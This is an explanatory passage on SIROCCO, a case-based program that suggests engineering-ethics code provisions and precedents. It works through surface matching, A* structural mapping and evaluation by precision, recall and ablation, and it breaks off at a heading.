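Some of these losses matter less than others for a program that only suggests what to read. Provision I.1 is relevant to the drums whether the danger was likely or just possible, and a user who is shown Case 89-7 can read the full opinion and weigh the details. A loss does more harm when the missing detail would have pointed to a different provision or a closer precedent, because the user may never see that provision or precedent.

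### Why McLaren and Ashley transcribed by hand

McLaren and Ashley considered natural language, rather than a restricted language, the ideal medium for describing an ethical problem, but programs in the late 1990s could not process complex case texts. Researchers were working on programs that could, with results that McLaren and Ashley considered promising but still limited. They also noted that these methods often assumed someone had already designed a representation for the program to use. Automatic reading would have spared people the work of entering cases, but someone would still have had to decide what a fact is and which facts count as similar.

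The language for describing cases was a compromise between two risks. If the language is too free, people will describe similar events so differently that a program cannot match them. GREBE, an earlier program for workers' compensation cases, let users describe events flexibly, and the resulting variation threatened to make its matching method fail. The other risk, which had been the trouble with Truth-Teller, is a language so strict that people entering cases cannot say what happened.

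McLaren and Ashley admit that transcribing a case is "by no means easy or quick", and a user has to go through nearly the same steps before she gets any suggestions. An engineer worried about some drums would need to learn the language, find the right primitives among 190 and work out the time relations. She could spend that time reading old opinions instead. McLaren and Ashley thought that further programming could automate more of the entry process. *ProEthica* (2026) describes a system of the same name that removes most of this work by using language models to extract nine types of component from the text of a case.

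## How SIROCCO finds past cases and suggests provisions

SIROCCO first uses *surface matching*, which compares cases by the types of fact they share and ignores how those facts fit together. It then applies *structural mapping* to a fixed number of high-scoring cases. This step tries to pair the facts and people in the new problem with those in each past case, keeping the pairings consistent and the events in the same order. SIROCCO uses these pairings to select the provisions and past cases it suggests.

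The worked examples below treat Case 92-6 as a new problem, as if the board had not yet decided it. In that case, Technician A suspected that drums held hazardous waste, and his supervisor, Engineer B, gave the client only a vague warning. The examples encode the past cases much more simply than SIROCCO's transcripts do, and their weights, costs and selection rules are illustrative, not the program's own settings.

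### Comparing counts of fact types

Surface matching turns each case into a list of counts, one for each type of fact. If the new problem *N* contains *nᵢ* facts of type *i*, a past case *P* contains *pᵢ* of them, and *wᵢ* is the weight of that type, the score is

score(*N*, *P*) = *w*₁*n*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*n*₂*p*₂ + … + *wₖnₖpₖ*

This sum is a *weighted dot product*. A fact type adds to the score only if it occurs in both cases, because otherwise one of the two counts is zero.

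The example below uses six fact types and a library of three cases: the dangerous apartment building (90-5), the building deficiencies covered by an agreement (89-7) and the home inspection report (82-2).

| Fact type | Drums | Case 90-5 | Case 89-7 | Case 82-2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hires | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Inspects or tests | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Believes in or knows of a danger | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
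| Informs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Instructs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Does not inform | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The drums case has two facts about hiring because the client hires Engineer B's firm and later hires another firm to remove the material. Case 82-2 has two facts about informing because the engineer sends his report to both the buyer and the real estate firm.

If every weight were 1, Case 90-5 would score 8, Case 89-7 would score 7 and Case 82-2 would score 5. The last score looks too high for a case about a sound house. It comes entirely from the hiring, the inspection and the reports, which are what engineers do in most cases, ethical or not. The weights in the table correct for this by giving 0.2 to any type that occurs in all three past cases. The scores become

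- Case 90-5: 0.4 + 0.2 + 2 + 0.2 + 1 + 1 = 4.8
- Case 89-7: 0.4 + 0.2 + 2 + 0.2 + 0 + 1 = 3.8
- Case 82-2: 0.4 + 0.2 + 0 + 0.4 + 0 + 0 = 1.0

If two cases go forward, they are 90-5 and 89-7. The same two would have gone forward with equal weights, but the gap between them and Case 82-2 is now much wider. That would matter in a library where only a few of dozens of cases can go forward.

A plain dot product also favors long cases. A version of Case 90-5 that listed every fact twice would score 9.6 instead of 4.8, although it would be no more similar to the drums case. One remedy is to divide each score by the lengths of the two lists, so that doubling a case's facts no longer changes its score. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. With equal weights, this gives 0.94 for Case 90-5, 0.90 for Case 89-7 and 0.59 for Case 82-2.

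The result also depends on which level of the fact hierarchy the program compares. McLaren and Ashley varied this level in their 1999 experiment. Comparing broad classes produces more matches, but some of those matches are not very meaningful.

### Why there is a second stage

The counts do not record who did what, or when. If Engineer B had warned the client before hearing the technician's suspicion, every number in the drums column would be the same.

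Structural mapping can detect such differences, but it takes far more computation. The published transcript of the drums case has 14 facts. If a past case has three critical facts (those that the board's opinion ties to a provision), there are 14 × 13 × 12 = 2,184 ways to match each of them to a different fact in the transcript. With six critical facts, there are over two million. A dot product needs only a few multiplications for each fact type, so a program can compute one for every case in the library and use structural mapping on only a few.

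Psychologists had used the same two-stage design to model human memory. In *MAC/FAC*, Forbus, Gentner and Law (1994) wanted to explain why people weigh structural similarity more heavily when they compare two things already in mind, but rely more on superficial similarity when something reminds them of an earlier experience. Structural similarity alone does sometimes remind people of an earlier experience. In their model, the first stage needs little computation and compares lists of counts, called content vectors, while the second compares structure. The dot product of two content vectors estimates how well the full descriptions would match.

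SIROCCO and the model have different purposes, so their first stages should be judged differently. Forbus and colleagues wanted their model to favor superficial resemblances because people do. An engineer using SIROCCO gains nothing from that tendency, since she could have recalled the obviously similar cases without help. For her, surface matching is useful only because it reduces computation, and she loses a useful case whenever it screens out one with a similar structure but few fact types in common.

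### Pairing people as well as facts

Structural mapping looks for counterparts to a past case's critical facts. It can ignore the rest of the case, so the drums do not need a counterpart for the tenants' lawsuit in Case 90-5. Three critical facts from that case are enough for an example:

- *Danger*: Engineer A believes that the building is dangerous.
- *Instruction*: the attorney instructs Engineer A to keep the defects confidential.
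- *Silence*: Engineer A does not inform the authorities that the building is dangerous.

Each seems to have an obvious match in the transcript of the drums case. In fact 6, Technician A believes the samples may be hazardous; in fact 10, Engineer B instructs Technician A to record that the samples exist; and in fact 12, Engineer B does not tell the client what the technician believes. These facts also occur in the right order.

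But the people in the two cases don't match up. In the apartment case, Engineer A believes there is a danger, receives the instruction and stays silent. In the drums case, Technician A believes there is a danger and receives the instruction, but Engineer B stays silent. Mapping Engineer A to Technician A puts the wrong person in fact 12, and mapping him to Engineer B puts the wrong person in facts 6 and 10. Since each person in one case may have only one counterpart in the other, a consistent mapping can't include all three pairs.

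A program without the requirement that people stay the same would find a perfect match here. It would also find one in a story about three unrelated people, where one believed a bridge was unsafe, another received an instruction, and a third failed to pass on some news. The board condemned Engineer A because he both knew of the danger and kept quiet about it, and only that requirement preserves the connection between the two.

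The order of events is a similar constraint. Engineer A believed there was a danger before he failed to report it, so the partner of *danger* must come before the partner of *silence*. McLaren and Ashley report that SIROCCO used the order of events to help judge whether and how someone had violated a norm, and whether two cases were analogous at a deeper level. But when they tested what this added to retrieval, the result was negative, so the case for including it rests more on what makes a good comparison than on measured success.

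### Searching for the cheapest mapping

When no perfect mapping exists, SIROCCO finds the best available one using A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard method for identifying the series of choices with the lowest total penalty.

For example, a driver wants the shortest route to a distant city, and a program has worked out several partial routes. For each one, the program adds the distance covered so far, *g*, to an estimate of the distance still to go, *h*, to get *f* = *g* + *h*. At every step, it extends the partial route with the lowest *f*. The straight-line distance to the city is a safe estimate for *h* because no road can be shorter.

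A safe estimate never exceeds the true remaining distance, which guarantees the best answer. Suppose the lowest *f* on the list belongs to a complete route of 300 miles. Every other route on the list has an *f* of at least 300 and can't turn out shorter than its *f*, so the program can stop without exploring the rest.

To apply A* to cases, one has to define three things:

- **State.** A state is a partial mapping: the critical facts considered so far, with the partner of each or a note that it has none, and the pairs of people that follow from those choices.
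- **Cost so far.** In this example, a pair of facts of the same type costs 0, and a pair that matches only in a broader class costs 1. Leaving a critical fact without a partner costs 3, or 5 if that fact is the conduct whose ethics was in question.
- **Estimate of remaining cost.** For each critical fact not yet considered, the program takes the cheapest choice that is consistent with the pairs already made, then adds these costs together. It does not check whether those choices are consistent with one another, so the sum may be too low but never too high.

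In Case 90-5, the questioned conduct is *silence*. To keep the search small, suppose that *danger* can pair with fact 6, or at a cost of 1 with fact 7, in which Technician A *knows* that the site may be hazardous. *Instruction* can pair only with fact 10, and *silence* only with fact 12. The search then takes four steps:

| Step | Partial mapping extended | Results, as *g* + *h* = *f* |
|---|---|---|
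| 1 | Empty | *Danger*–6: 0 + 5 = 5<br>*Danger*–7: 1 + 5 = 6<br>*Danger* unpaired: 3 + 0 = 3 |
| 2 | *Danger* unpaired | *Instruction*–10: 3 + 5 = 8<br>*Instruction* unpaired: 6 + 0 = 6 |
| 3 | *Danger*–6 | *Instruction*–10: 0 + 5 = 5<br>*Instruction* unpaired: 3 + 5 = 8 |
| 4 | *Danger*–6, *instruction*–10 | *Silence* unpaired: 5 + 0 = 5 (complete) |

In step 1, pairing *danger* with fact 6 adds no cost, but it makes Technician A the counterpart of Engineer A. This leaves *silence* without a partner, because fact 12 is about Engineer B, and the estimate immediately includes the resulting cost of 5. Leaving *danger* unpaired has a lower *f*, so the search tries it first. Its estimate of 0 is too low, because *instruction* and *silence* each have a partner available but cannot both be paired. The search discovers this in step 2 and returns to fact 6. It stops when it reaches a complete mapping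 with a cost of 5, because everything else on the list has an *f* of at least 6.

### Who corresponds to whom

The best-scoring mapping therefore makes Technician A the counterpart of the apartment engineer and Engineer B the counterpart of the attorney. The analogy has some merit, because Technician A knew of a possible danger, asked for direction and received an instruction that did nothing about it. One might well ask whether he should have gone over his supervisor's head, but the user asked about Engineer B.

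The trouble arises because Fact 9 in the transcript records that Technician A *informs* Engineer B of his belief, but no fact records what Engineer B then believed. A human reader infers this without noticing, but the program can't unless someone has given it a rule that people believe what they are told, and such a rule would often be wrong.

Suppose the person entering the case adds fact 9a, that Engineer B believes the samples may be hazardous. This is a fair inference, since he later described the material to the client as "questionable". *Danger* can now pair with 9a and *silence* with 12, and both facts are about Engineer B. *Instruction* has no partner, because nobody told Engineer B to keep quiet. The total cost is 3, which is less than 5, so Engineer B becomes the counterpart of Engineer A.

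The order of events affects this mapping too. If Engineer B had given his vague warning before he heard from the technician, 9a would come after 12, and the program could not use both pairs. The lowest-cost mapping would again match Technician A with the apartment engineer, at a cost of 5.

These results depend heavily on the costs. In the original transcript, for example, *instruction* and fact 10 have the same main type but nearly opposite content, because the attorney wanted Engineer A to keep something confidential and Engineer B wanted Technician A to write something down. If that difference cost 2, the mapping with Technician A as the apartment engineer would cost 7. Pairing only *silence* with fact 12 and making Engineer B the counterpart of Engineer A would then have a lower cost, 6, even without fact 9a.

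The scheme above also treats a missing danger and a missing instruction as equally serious. That seems wrong for II.1.a, the provision on notifying others when someone overrules an engineer and life or property is in danger. The board applied the duty to protect the public when nobody had told the engineer to keep quiet, but it is hard to see how the duty could apply without any danger. A better scheme might require a matching fact for some critical facts and merely favor one for others. But someone would have to decide which facts require a match, and the board's opinions don't usually make that clear.

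### From matched facts to provisions

A past case may have several provisions attached, each linked to its own critical facts. A new problem can closely match the critical facts for one provision but not those for another, so copying every provision from the most similar case would be crude. The following table uses plausible links for Cases 90-5 and 89-7 and shows how many of their critical facts match facts in the drums case when fact 9a is included.

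| Past case | Provision | Critical facts | Share with partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90-5 | II.1.a, notify others of an overruled judgment and danger | Danger, instruction, silence | 2 of 3 |
| 90-5 | II.1.c, do not disclose without consent | Instruction, silence | 1 of 2 |
| 89-7 | I.1, hold public safety paramount | Danger, silence | 2 of 2 |
| 89-7 | II.1.c, do not disclose without consent | Agreement, silence | 1 of 2 |

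Each link works like a vote for its provision, and closer matches count for more. The program needs a rule for combining the votes and a threshold for deciding which provisions to suggest.

Adding the shares gives 1 for I.1 (public safety), about 0.67 for II.1.a and 1 for II.1.c (confidentiality). Confidentiality ties with public safety because the library has two links to it, although neither matches well. Taking only the best match for each provision lowers II.1.c to 0.5 and leaves the other two scores unchanged. With a threshold of 0.6, a program that added the shares would suggest all three provisions, while one that took the best match would leave out confidentiality.

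Neither rule is clearly better. Addition favors provisions that the board cites often. This can be reasonable, because a provision that came up in ten similar cases will probably come up again, but a frequently cited provision might also get onto every list by adding up many weak matches. Taking the best match avoids this problem, but it relies on a single past case and on how one person transcribed it.

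A provision also needs enough votes from cases that passed the surface stage. SIROCCO therefore cannot suggest a provision that appears only in opinions that surface matching has ruled out, however it combines the votes.

### From matched facts to past cases

The obvious cases to suggest are those that match the new problem, here Cases 90-5 and 89-7. SIROCCO also stores the board's citations of earlier cases, which McLaren expected to be useful for prediction too.

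Citations can recover a case that surface matching missed. In the example, Case 82-2 scored 1.0 and did not go forward, but the board discussed it in Case 90-5. If the program follows the citations in Case 90-5, it finds Case 82-2, along with Case 84-5, about the dangerous project that lacked a full-time representative.

Case 82-2 has few facts in common with the drums, so an engineer might wonder why it was on her list. In its discussion of Case 90-5, the board explained why confidentiality prevailed over disclosure for the house but not for the apartment building. She needs to understand that distinction to judge the drums, and a program that searched only for similar facts would have shown her only cases with one of the two outcomes.

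With each further citation a program follows, the reason for the citation is less likely to apply to the original case. The apartment building case is relevant to the drums case because it concerns danger and secrecy, and Case 84-5 is relevant to the apartment building case because it concerns danger. But a case cited in 84-5 might concern only the duties of an on-site representative. A program might therefore give a cited case less weight than the case that cites it.

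### Noting that one provision may override another

The suggested provisions can conflict, as I.1 and II.1.c do over the drums. SIROCCO can add a remark that one provision may override another, which helps someone who doesn't know that the board has faced the conflict before.

Such a remark requires a past case in which the board ranked the two duties, and it makes sense only if both provisions are relevant to the new problem. In the example, Case 90-5 could supply the ranking of public safety above confidentiality, and the program would make the remark if it had suggested both provisions. If it had dropped II.1.c for lack of votes, the user would see only provisions that favor reporting and might not notice the conflict.

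The word "may" is needed because the ranking does not automatically apply to a new case. The board might have held that safety overrides confidentiality when the danger is clear but not when it is only suspected. A remark based on Case 90-5 would have been the same whether or not the board drew that distinction.

### A possible answer for the drums

With votes added together and citations followed for one step, the example produces this answer:

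| Part of the answer | Suggestion | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions | I.1 | Case 89-7, all critical facts matched |
| | II.1.a | Case 90-5, two of three matched |
| | II.1.c | Cases 89-7 and 90-5, half matched in each |
| Past cases | 89-7 and 90-5 | Similar critical facts |
| | 82-2 and 84-5 | Cited in Case 90-5 |
| Remark | II.1.a may override II.1.c | Case 90-5 |

The list compares fairly well with the board's treatment of Case 92-6. The board put Engineer B's obligation to the public first, so provision I.1 and Case 89-7 belong on the list. An engineer in a similar situation would recognize her problem in Cases 89-7 and 90-5.

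The suggestion of II.1.c is more doubtful. The provision protects a client's information from outsiders, so it could explain why Engineer B did not go to the authorities, but not why he withheld the technician's suspicion from the client, which is the questioned conduct in fact 12. The mapping obscured this difference by pairing the client in the drums case, whom Engineer B did not inform, with the authorities in Case 90-5, whom Engineer A did not inform.

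A program could prevent that pairing by never matching a client with a public authority, since the transcripts record the type of every person and organization. But then *Silence* would have no match, and Case 90-5 would look much less similar to the drums case, even though an engineer dealing with the drums would certainly want to read it.

The answer also omits I.4, which requires an engineer to be a faithful agent or trustee of the client and is the provision closest to the duty the board ranked below public safety in Case 92-6. I.4 is missing because none of the four links in the example includes it, and a larger library might well supply it. The code's provisions on honesty are missing for the same reason, although the board thought Engineer B should have been more forthright.

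### Why the program stops there

SIROCCO's library records the board's conclusions, so the program could have copied the verdict of the past case with the closest mapping. That would have given the right answer for the drums, because Case 90-5 is a good match and the board condemned the silence in both cases.

But a copied verdict can easily mislead. If a program matched a new problem to both Case 82-2 and Case 90-5 and reported only that the conduct was probably unethical, the user would not know whether to speak up or keep quiet. A verdict makes sense only with the specific conduct the board judged, so the program must find the right counterpart to that conduct in the new problem. This can easily fail, as it did with the original transcript of the drums case, where the best-scoring mapping did not match Engineer B's silence to anything.

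The method also cannot weigh one consideration against another. A cost of 3 measures how much two descriptions differ, not how much the difference matters morally. In the example, the missing instruction adds to the cost, but the fact that nobody had tested the drums does not, because both cases contain a belief in a danger. Someone deciding what Engineer B should have done would probably care more about the missing test.

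*Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* gives two broader reasons for caution: ethical theories are hard to turn into programs without simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretation, and people base ethical decisions on varied premises and beliefs that are not fully understood and are often tied to religion.

That argument is weaker for SIROCCO than for a program meant to handle ethics in general. The board works from a written code and publishes its conclusions, and an engineer's religion should make little difference to whether provision II.1.a covers some drums. A program could try to predict whether the board would call Engineer B's conduct ethical, and a researcher could check the prediction against the board's opinion. Since verdicts could be checked this way, the lack of a standard does not explain why SIROCCO gives no verdict.

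The better reason is that a verdict would not help the user much. The board usually judges whether someone's past conduct was ethical, but an engineer with a current problem wants to know what to do next. Even if she learned that silence would be unethical, she would still have to decide whom to tell. Past opinions can help her decide because they explain what earlier engineers did and what the board thought they should have done. A one-word prediction, even if correct, would omit all of this and might discourage her from reading further.

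### What is left for the user

The user first has to check that the past case is comparable to her own. For Case 90-5, she should ask who in her situation corresponds to Engineer A and whether the people left uninformed are in a similar position. This is easier than finding the case herself, but she has to read the full opinion because the program's version omits most of what the board considered.

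She then has to consider the unmatched critical facts. Nobody told Engineer B to keep quiet. This could make his conduct better than Engineer A's, because he never went along with a request to conceal a known danger, or worse, because he had no instruction to blame. The board's remarks in Case 90-5 support treating the instruction as unimportant. A user could reach that view by reading the opinion, but not from a mapping cost of 3.

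Some of what she needs is not in any opinion. Engineer B could have had the samples analyzed, and the result might have settled much of the matter before anyone had to rank the duties. He could also have looked up what the law required if the drums held hazardous waste. Neither step follows from the provisions or past cases on the list, although a good engineer reading the apartment building case might notice that Engineer A had found actual defects and decide to find out what was in the drums.

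## How well SIROCCO predicted the board's citations

SIROCCO predicted relevant provisions and past cases more accurately when it could use the links between provisions and facts. McLaren and Ashley presented the first evidence for this in 2000. In his 2003 article, McLaren reported that the full program outperformed both a version that could not use the links and a full-text retrieval program, which looks for similar wording.

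An earlier experiment could not have shown this. McLaren and Ashley (1999) tested only the surface stage, which never consults the links.

### Who decides what is relevant

To score a program's suggestions, a researcher needs a list of correct ones. As far as is known, the list for SIROCCO came from the board's own citations. (Ethicists graded the output of Truth-Teller, McLaren and Ashley's earlier program, but that was a separate evaluation.)

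To test SIROCCO on Case 92-6, a researcher would take the opinion out of the library and give the program only the facts about Engineer B and the drums. She would then compare the program's suggestions with the provisions and past cases that the board cited.

The board's citations are a suitable standard for testing McLaren's hypothesis, which is about predicting what is relevant. He treats the people who write such opinions as expert decision-makers, so their citations count as an expert answer. The board also chose its citations without seeing the program's suggestions. A panel of ethicists shown those suggestions might be too generous, because a safety provision can start to look relevant once someone has proposed it. Each new opinion also provides another test case without the need for a panel.

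Rauch (2026) applies the same standard in *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation*, scoring ProEthica partly by whether it finds the precedents that boards cited.

### Precision, recall and the F-measure

Let *C* be the set of provisions that the board cited and *S* the set that the program suggested. *Precision* is the share of suggestions that the board also cited, and *recall* is the share of the board's citations that the program suggested:

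precision = |*C* ∩ *S*| / |*S*|

recall = |*C* ∩ *S*| / |*C*|

Suppose the board cited four provisions and a program suggested six, including three of the board's four. Precision is 3/6 = 0.50, so the board did not cite half of the program's suggestions. Recall is 3/4 = 0.75, so the program missed a quarter of the provisions the board cited.

Either number is easy to raise at the expense of the other. A program that suggested all 74 provisions in McLaren and Ashley's count of the code would have perfect recall and be useless. The *F-measure* combines the two numbers. Its usual form, F₁, is the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*:

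F₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

For the example, this gives 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.60. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so the program that suggests the whole code scores 0.10, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.53.

F₁ treats precision and recall as equally important. A more general version uses a number *β* to set the balance:

F_β = (1 + *β*²)*PR* / (*β*²*P* + *R*)

Setting *β* to 2 gives more weight to recall. The next table compares three invented programs on a case in which the board cited four provisions.

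| Program | Suggestions | Also cited by the board | Precision | Recall | F₁ | F₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Generous | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Whole code | 74 | 4 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

The program that lists fewer provisions scores higher on F₁, and the one that lists more scores higher on F₂. F₂ seems the better guide for SIROCCO's intended users. An engineer who gets an irrelevant provision loses a minute reading it, but if the program leaves out the provision on notifying the authorities, she may never learn that it exists. A longer list helps only up to a point, because she will stop reading if most of it is useless.

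A scorer also has to decide what counts as a match. An exact comparison is too harsh if the board cites canon I.1, on public safety, and a program suggests rule II.1, which has nearly the same meaning. It would count one wrong suggestion and one missed provision.

A prediction could instead count as correct if it falls in the same subject group as the provision the board cited. The group "Duty to the Public" contains eight of the 74 provisions, so a random guess would have an 8 in 74 chance of matching a citation of I.1, compared with 1 in 74 under exact matching. This rule raises the scores of all programs, including those that guess, so scores under the two rules are not directly comparable.

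### What the program loses without the links

An *ablation experiment* removes one part of a system and measures how much worse the rest performs. McLaren removed the operationalization information, which records how the board tied provisions to facts. This is a good way to test his hypothesis because the two versions of the program otherwise share the same design. If he had only compared SIROCCO with another program, a difference in scores could have come from many other differences between them.

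The drums example suggests why the links help. A program that has the links and takes the best match for each provision scores public safety (I.1) at 1, notifying others (II.1.a) at about 0.67 and confidentiality (II.1.c) at 0.5. Without the links, a simple program could only give each provision the similarity score of the whole case it came from. I.1 would score 0.90, from Case 89-7, and the other two would score 0.94, from Case 90-5. These scores are too close to give almost any basis for ranking the provisions.

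Things get worse if a past case raised a side issue. The attorney in Case 90-5 hired Engineer A to testify as well as to inspect. Suppose the board had cited a provision about testimony and linked it only to that fact. Nobody testifies about the drums, so with the links the provision would score 0. Without them it would score 0.94, the same as the provision on notifying others. (McLaren's ablated program need not have scored provisions in exactly this way, but any program that knows only what the board cited will have trouble telling the main issue from the side issue.)

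Because the experiment removed the questioned conduct, the critical facts and their order all at once, its result does not show how much each contributed. McLaren and Ashley's separate test of the order of events found no benefit for retrieval, so the gain probably came mostly from knowing which facts were critical. That would help anyone building a successor, because a list of critical facts is easier to write than one that also records their order.

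Hindsight might also account for some of the gain. Scoring against the board's citations requires test problems that the board has already decided, so whoever transcribes them can read the board's reasons first. A transcriber who knows that the board wanted Engineer B to be more forthright is more likely to infer fact 12, his silence about the technician's belief, which is the kind of fact that a link to a public safety provision will match.

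Hindsight in the transcripts could favor one version of the program over the other, even though both use the same transcripts. A transcript that highlights the facts the board cared about is more useful to a program that looks for those facts than to one that compares whole cases. To rule this out, somebody would have to transcribe the test cases from the board's statement of facts alone, without seeing the discussion and conclusion.

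### Comparing cases by their words

A full-text retrieval program needs no transcripts. It compares the words of a new problem with those of each stored opinion, usually giving rare words more weight. A common formula for the weight of a word in a document is

weight = *t* × ln(*N* / *d*)

where *t* is the number of times the word occurs in the document, *N* is the number of documents and *d* is the number that contain the word. In a library of 64 opinions, a word like "engineer" that occurs in all of them gets a weight of *t* × ln 1 = 0. If "hazardous" occurs in four opinions, each occurrence counts for ln 16, or about 2.8.

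Matching words works well when similar problems are described in similar words. For the case with the drums, a program that matches words would retrieve other opinions about hazardous waste, including any that concern only fees or who should sign the plans. It would be unlikely to retrieve Case 90-5, which involves an apartment building. SIROCCO can connect the two cases because its vocabulary represents both the drums and the building as a belief in a danger.

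McLaren attributes SIROCCO's better performance to the extensionally defined principles and the board's citations of earlier cases, both of which the full-text program lacked. This explanation is plausible, but the programs also differed in their input. People had rewritten SIROCCO's cases in a vocabulary designed to bring out what the cases had in common, while the full-text program worked from the board's prose. Some of SIROCCO's advantage may therefore come from the transcription, which would have helped even without any links. The ablation is better evidence that the links helped because it holds the transcription constant.

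The citations are easier to separate from the rest of SIROCCO than the links are. Without any transcripts, a text program could find the most similar opinions and add the cases they cite. If it then did nearly as well as SIROCCO, most of the transcription work would have added very little. The case for the links would be stronger if the program still did much worse. Provisions could be tested the same way, by having the program suggest those listed in the retrieved opinions.

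The full-text program also had no engineer to refine its searches, as it would in practice. *Trusty Guide Helps Students Find Their Way on the Ethical Path* (Ingraham and Siegel, 2019) describes an upgrade to NSPE's searchable database that lets users move easily from a case to the relevant sections of the code. Today SIROCCO would be competing with a person using this database, who can try "public safety" after getting poor results for "drums".

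### How good is a good score?

An engineer cannot tell how far to trust a program just from knowing that it beats another. If SIROCCO's F₁ were 0.30 and the ablated version's 0.20, the links would be valuable to a researcher, but the engineer's list would still be mostly wrong or mostly incomplete. If the scores were 0.80 and 0.70, the gap would be the same, but she could nearly rely on the list.

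Almost any sensible method will score better than a program that suggests provisions at random without looking at the case. Suppose again that the board cited four of the code's 74 provisions and the program suggests six. The expected number of shared provisions is 6 × 4 / 74, or about 0.32, which gives a precision of about 0.05 and a recall of about 0.08.

A stronger baseline always suggests the six provisions the board cites most often. If the board cited these in 40, 30, 30, 20, 20 and 20 percent of its opinions, an average of 1.6 of the six suggestions would match its citations in a given case. With four citations per case, that means a precision of 0.27 and a recall of 0.40, even though the baseline ignores the facts of the case. The percentages are invented, but a board that handles the same kinds of problems year after year must cite some provisions more than others. A retrieval program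 is useful only to the extent that it outperforms this baseline, and it has to do so on cases where the right answer includes provisions outside those six.

Finding the right past case is harder than suggesting canon I.1 whenever someone might get hurt. There are hundreds of past cases, and the board rarely or never cites most of them, so a program that always suggested the same few would do badly. A single score for provisions and cases together would hide this difference, because a program could score well by getting the common provisions right while rarely finding a useful precedent.

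A small library also limits recall for past cases. If the board cites three earlier opinions and SIROCCO's library contains only one of them, a program that suggests only cases from that library cannot get a recall above 0.33, however well it compares cases. Following the citations in stored cases raises this limit, since a stored opinion can cite a case that nobody has transcribed.

A perfect score isn't a realistic target, because two groups of qualified engineers given the same facts would presumably agree on many provisions but not all. If a second group's citations scored 0.70 against the board's, a program that scored 0.60 would be nearly as good as a competent human panel, and one that scored 0.95 would probably have learned the board's quirks. Having a second group cite provisions for even twenty cases would make SIROCCO's scores far easier to interpret.

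### What the board leaves out

The most serious problem with using the board's citations to score a program is that the board writes to justify a conclusion and can stop once it has done so. If one precedent about a concealed danger is enough, the board need not cite the others. A program that suggests a second, equally good precedent is then penalized for it.

Omissions by the board can only lower measured precision, but they can raise or lower measured recall. In the earlier example, the program made six suggestions, three of which the board had cited, and scored 0.50 for precision and 0.75 for recall. If the board passed over four other relevant provisions and the program suggested two of them, its true precision is 5/6, or 0.83. There were eight relevant provisions in all, so its true recall is 5/8, or 0.63.

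The board's omissions probably affect both versions of SIROCCO equally for the most part, which would leave the ablation result intact. But the links come from the board's own explanations, so a program that uses them may reproduce the board's habits along with its sense of relevance. If the board always cites the same case for danger and ignores a better one, the full program might do the same and score well, while the ablated version might lose points for suggesting the better case. This hardly matters for McLaren's hypothesis about prediction, but it does matter to an engineer who wants the better case.

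To remedy this, researchers who evaluate search engines typically pool the suggestions of all the competing programs and have people judge each one without knowing which program produced it. For SIROCCO, ethicists would need to judge only the suggestions that the board had not cited. This would reintroduce some of the generous judging that makes panels unreliable, but it would affect every program equally.

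Scoring against a list of citations also gives every citation equal weight. In Case 92-6, the board's decision depended on the priority of public safety, which is provision I.1. A program that found I.1 but missed a minor provision would get the same recall as one that did the reverse, although only the first would have been useful to Engineer B.

### Old opinions and changing habits

NSPE warns that opinions from before 1980 may no longer be valid, which further complicates scoring. A 1965 opinion could be a correct answer to a test problem from 1975, because the board relied on it, but bad advice for an engineer with a problem today. Researchers can use cases from both periods to study how the board reasoned, but they should probably score the program only on recent cases to judge whether it is safe to consult.

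Revisions to the code also interfere with scoring. If NSPE renumbers a provision, the old and new numbers look like different answers unless someone has matched them up. If it rewrites the provision, someone has to decide whether citations to the old and new versions count as the same answer.

A program that searches the whole catalog can lose points for suggesting opinions written after the test case. The board could not have cited a 1998 opinion when it decided the drums case in 1992, so a program that suggests one is marked wrong even if the opinion is relevant. Later opinions can also reveal the answer. If the board discussed the drums case in 1998 alongside some earlier case, a program that follows citations might find that earlier case through an opinion that had not yet been written in 1992. Limiting the library to opinions older than the test case solves both problems, but it leaves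 very few precedents to find for the early cases.

The board's membership changes too, and newer members may cite more or fewer cases, or prefer the specific clauses to the canons. Links taken from older opinions would then predict citations in newer opinions less well than in opinions from the same period. A simple check would be to build the library from one decade's opinions and test it on the next decade's. A sharp drop in the scores would suggest that the links reflected a particular board's habits more than the meaning of the code.

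### Do people reason better with it?

None of these scores measures how the list affects the engineer who reads it. A list that agrees perfectly with the board's could still confuse her or lead her to copy the verdict of the first case, and she might find the one opinion that prompts her to act in a list that agrees only moderately.

Sherratt (2006), in *Towards the Generalisation of a Case-Based Aiding System*, came closer to testing this, with a different tool that retrieves analyzed cases in computing ethics. Sherratt kept artificial intelligence out of the reasoning so that students had to evaluate the issues themselves. The tool was tried on students in Wolverhampton and Kuala Lumpur, and the evaluation examined which students changed their ethical viewpoint after using it, on which issues, and whether they moved from "no" to "yes" or from "yes" to "no".

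A student's change of mind shows that a tool had an effect, which a comparison with the board's citations can't show, but it doesn't show that the student now reasons better. If two students swap positions on the same scenario, they can't both have moved toward the right answer. Asking users whether they found a system helpful, as Rauch did with engineering-trained evaluators of ProEthica, has a similar problem, since people can find a misleading precedent very helpful.

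A better experiment would give the same unfamiliar problem to three groups of engineers, one using SIROCCO, one using NSPE's searchable database and one using only the text of the code. Each engineer would write what she would do and why, and ethicists who didn't know which tool she had used would grade the answers. They could check whether she noticed that two duties conflicted, whether she found out what she needed to know before acting, and whether she explained how her situation differed from the precedents she cited.

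The engineers in the SIROCCO group would also have to transcribe the problem themselves, because tests on prepared transcripts measure only how well the program retrieves when someone has already described the problem properly.

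## Why the program retrieves superficial matches, and when it should stay silent

A match between two cases is superficial if they share types of event but raise different moral questions. Many of the board's opinions involve a client who hires an engineer, an inspection or test, and a report, whether the dispute is about danger, fees or plagiarism. SIROCCO compares events, so it can return a past case that closely resembles the user's problem but doesn't help her understand it.

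### An invented case about credit

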